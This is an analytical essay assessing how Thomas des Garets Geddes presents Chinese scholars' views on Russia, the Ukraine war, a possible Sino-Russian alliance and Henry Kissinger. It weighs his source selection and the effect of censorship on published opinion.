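If Mokry is right, a reader needs to know where each scholar works and who listens to them. Geddes states the positions many of his sources hold, but he often vouches for people by reputation, calling them "renowned", "leading", "notable" or "prominent". Those words describe their standing among other scholars, not their access to leaders. He gives no institution for Zhao, on whom the commentary depends most.

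### Zhao Huasheng and the critics of Moscow

Zhao's case for staying close to Russia is mainly about security. The greatest strategic pressure on China comes from the sea, so good relations with Moscow give it a stable rear, both along their 4,300-kilometre border and in much of China's neighbourhood, where Russia still has influence. Beijing can then concentrate on its coast and on Taiwan. If China used force against Taiwan, Zhao would expect Russia to keep up relations and stay out of any sanctions, but not to give complete support. He would count it as a strategic success if Moscow merely declined to side with Washington.

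The economic argument also depends on a crisis. Russia accounts for only about 3 per cent of China's foreign trade, but Zhao thinks it might then be the only foreign oil supplier China could keep. He accepts that refusing to condemn the invasion has damaged China's image, especially in the West. But he thinks a single condemnation, combined with sanctions, would destroy trust that took decades to build, and he doubts Washington would treat China any better in return.

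Geddes calls Zhao's analysis "one of the most compelling" in light of how Beijing has behaved, praising how well it explains Chinese policy rather than endorsing the policy. He reasons that if China's leaders think as Zhao does, which he says is a bold assumption, they need Russia at least not to lose too badly, and their neutrality becomes harder to sustain. He finds it hard to imagine China openly shipping arms to Russia, but adds that there are "other ways of keeping a friend afloat".

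Other scholars in the commentary are much less comfortable with Russia. Feng Yujun, who directed the Centre for Russian and Central Asian Studies at Fudan University, sees an alarming "imperial logic" in Russia's denial that Ukraine is a nation. He dismisses Putin's conservatism as an empty tool for political advantage. Zhao Long of SIIS says that China wants to reform the international order carefully, whereas Russia hopes it will collapse. Even Wang Wen, a Russia sympathiser at Renmin University, asked the Russian nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin why the country's elite had not advised Putin to avoid conflict.

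The harshest passage dates from after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when Yuan Gang, then a professor at Peking University, asked whether China could recover Tuva, a region it had lost to the Soviet Union, by promising the inhabitants triple pay and holding a vote. He also asked whether Beijing would accept a Taiwanese vote for independence. Geddes puts Yuan at the extreme end of Chinese opinion and admits that he can't tell how close Xi is to it. He then turns to the government's actions, which are firmer evidence of policy than anything Yuan or Feng wrote. Beijing disowned its ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, after Lu appeared to question the legal status of the former Soviet states, and it has not recognised Russia's annexations in Ukraine.

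Geddes also suggests that people of Xi's generation must still remember Soviet bullying. Sinification's *Shi Yinhong on the Dangers of US-China Rivalry* similarly suggests that Shi might be better able to understand Xi's foreign policy because they were close in age, at 73 and 71, and had both lived through the Cultural Revolution and the Sino-Soviet split. The introduction hedges this with "I like to think", and the caution is warranted because Yuan and Lu knew the same history and drew very different conclusions from it.

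Censorship makes the balance of opinion hard to judge. Geddes notes in the RUSI commentary that censors have suppressed at least some criticism of the invasion and that scholars rarely call for distance from Moscow "for obvious reasons", so published criticism probably understates how much there is. He later wrote in Sinification that people often express unease about Russian policy when the subject comes up in private, although Feng's public attacks on Moscow still made him an outlier. In the same note he calls Zhao's views more mainstream and "politically correct". But Zhao's position would look mainstream in print whether most experts held it or only thought it safe to express.

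Geddes's own choices about what to translate matter too. At the Center for Strategic Translation's panel, Jude Blanchette of CSIS warned that such choices are very subjective and that people sometimes dig up a single document to support a story about China. The economist Xu Mingqi is a mild example of how the choice of extract can affect a reader's view of a writer. In the RUSI commentary, Xu says he cannot see China benefiting from the war. In the issue that Tuvia reprinted seven months earlier, Geddes had introduced him as someone who saw opportunities for China in the West's economic troubles. The two views are compatible, but a reader of only one piece would get a lopsided idea of Xu.

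In the commentary, Geddes also quotes Russia's critics more fully than its most enthusiastic Chinese supporters. He mentions "Russia apologists" who blame the war on Washington and NATO, but gives most space to Zhao's cautious realism and to people who are more critical. Sinification's later *Why China-Russia Ties Must be Strengthened* contrasted Feng's views with those of Wang Xiangsui, a former air force colonel who wants ever closer ties with Moscow.

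### Why he doubted a formal alliance

Geddes was partly replying to a British civil servant who had written under a pseudonym earlier that month. The civil servant thought China and Russia might eventually form some kind of formal alliance, apparently relying in part on two Chinese sources. One was Yan Xuetong, who has long wanted China to form alliances with some of its neighbours. Geddes points out that, by Yan's own account, most of his colleagues and the government have rejected the idea. The other was a report, almost ten years old, from CICIR, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Geddes answers it with a paper that Ding Xiaoxing, the head of CICIR's Eurasian institute, who favours partnership without an alliance, had published only a month before.

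None of the papers Geddes reviewed suggested that opinion was moving towards an alliance. Ding and Zhao think one would needlessly strain a fragile relationship. Ding fears that a new alliance could fail as the Sino-Soviet one did if the partners again became unequal. An alliance could also drag China into other countries' wars and harden the division of the world into two blocs. Wang Dong of Peking University allows that the two countries might feel compelled to ally if Washington put enough pressure on both.

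This is convincing as a rebuttal because it shows that the civil servant's Chinese evidence was out of date or unrepresentative, but it is weaker as a forecast. Non-alignment is official policy, so scholars who argue against an alliance may only be repeating the government's position, and their articles might be slow to reflect a private change of mind in Beijing. Their reasons matter more than how many of them agree. Zhao's list of what China gets from Russia is the most useful, since Beijing already has nearly all of it without a treaty.

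### Chinese scholars on Kissinger

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who helped restore relations with China in the 1970s, died on 29 November 2023. Xi praised him as an old friend of the Chinese people, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, went to the American embassy to offer condolences. In *What China Saw in Kissinger*, a guest post for Sinocism, des Garets Geddes attributes this regard partly to Kissinger's long personal contact with the country. Kissinger had met every Chinese leader since Mao and had paid attention to Chinese scholars and officials when their country most needed it. Some of those who wrote about him had met him dozens of times. Des Garets Geddes also acknowledges the cynical explanation, that Kissinger got access to China's leaders in return for praise and restraint.

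One of the less reverent reminiscences comes from Wang Jisi, a senior international relations scholar at Peking University. He recalls Kissinger pointing out that he kept his photograph with China's leader in front of the one with Japan's. Wang suspected that Kissinger switched them for Japanese visitors.

Wang Yizhou, also at Peking University, is much harsher. He tells Chinese readers that people in many parts of the world abhor Kissinger, and accuses Kissinger of secret diplomacy that was at times "unscrupulous and even murderous", including assassinations and the sacrifice of allies. Geddes presents this criticism alongside the tributes and notes that state media had been reluctant to criticise Kissinger at all. A third scholar, Sun Bingyan, says Kissinger did China good but always served American power.

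Much of the praise for Kissinger is a complaint about his successors. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University misses his pragmatism. Zheng Yongnian (whose views on AI were later published in Sinification) says Kissinger would have disliked today's "values-based diplomacy", and Zheng's research team urged Washington to return to Kissinger's "Machiavellian" tradition. Geddes concludes that several of these authors were projecting their own realism onto Kissinger. Greer had made a related point at the Center for Strategic Translation's panel, that Chinese commentary on America is often a safer way of talking about China.

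One piece of evidence for that realism is Geddes's quotation from Zhao Huasheng, who says that realist thinking still dominates relations between states, "and China is no exception". Zhao was probably not writing about Kissinger, because the same sentence appears at the top of the Sinification issue on his article about Russia and Ukraine. Geddes doesn't claim that he was, but the quotation appears among remarks by people who were, so most readers would assume it.

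Des Garets Geddes ends by warning against attributing a single cynical worldview to China's whole intellectual elite. Different schools of thought coexist, he argues, and one person can hold beliefs that seem to conflict. Wang Yizhou, for example, ends his attack by praising Kissinger's faith in diplomacy. But the evidence for disagreement is weaker than the contrast between Wang and the tributes suggests. Wang is the only critic des Garets Geddes quotes at length on Kissinger's morals, and most of the others share a dislike of values-based diplomacy that is also Beijing's official view. A Chinese professor also risks little by condemning a dead American. Feng Yujun was criticising the government of a man Xi calls his "dear friend", so the RUSI commentary is the stronger evidence that Chinese scholars disagree in public on questions that matter to the leadership.
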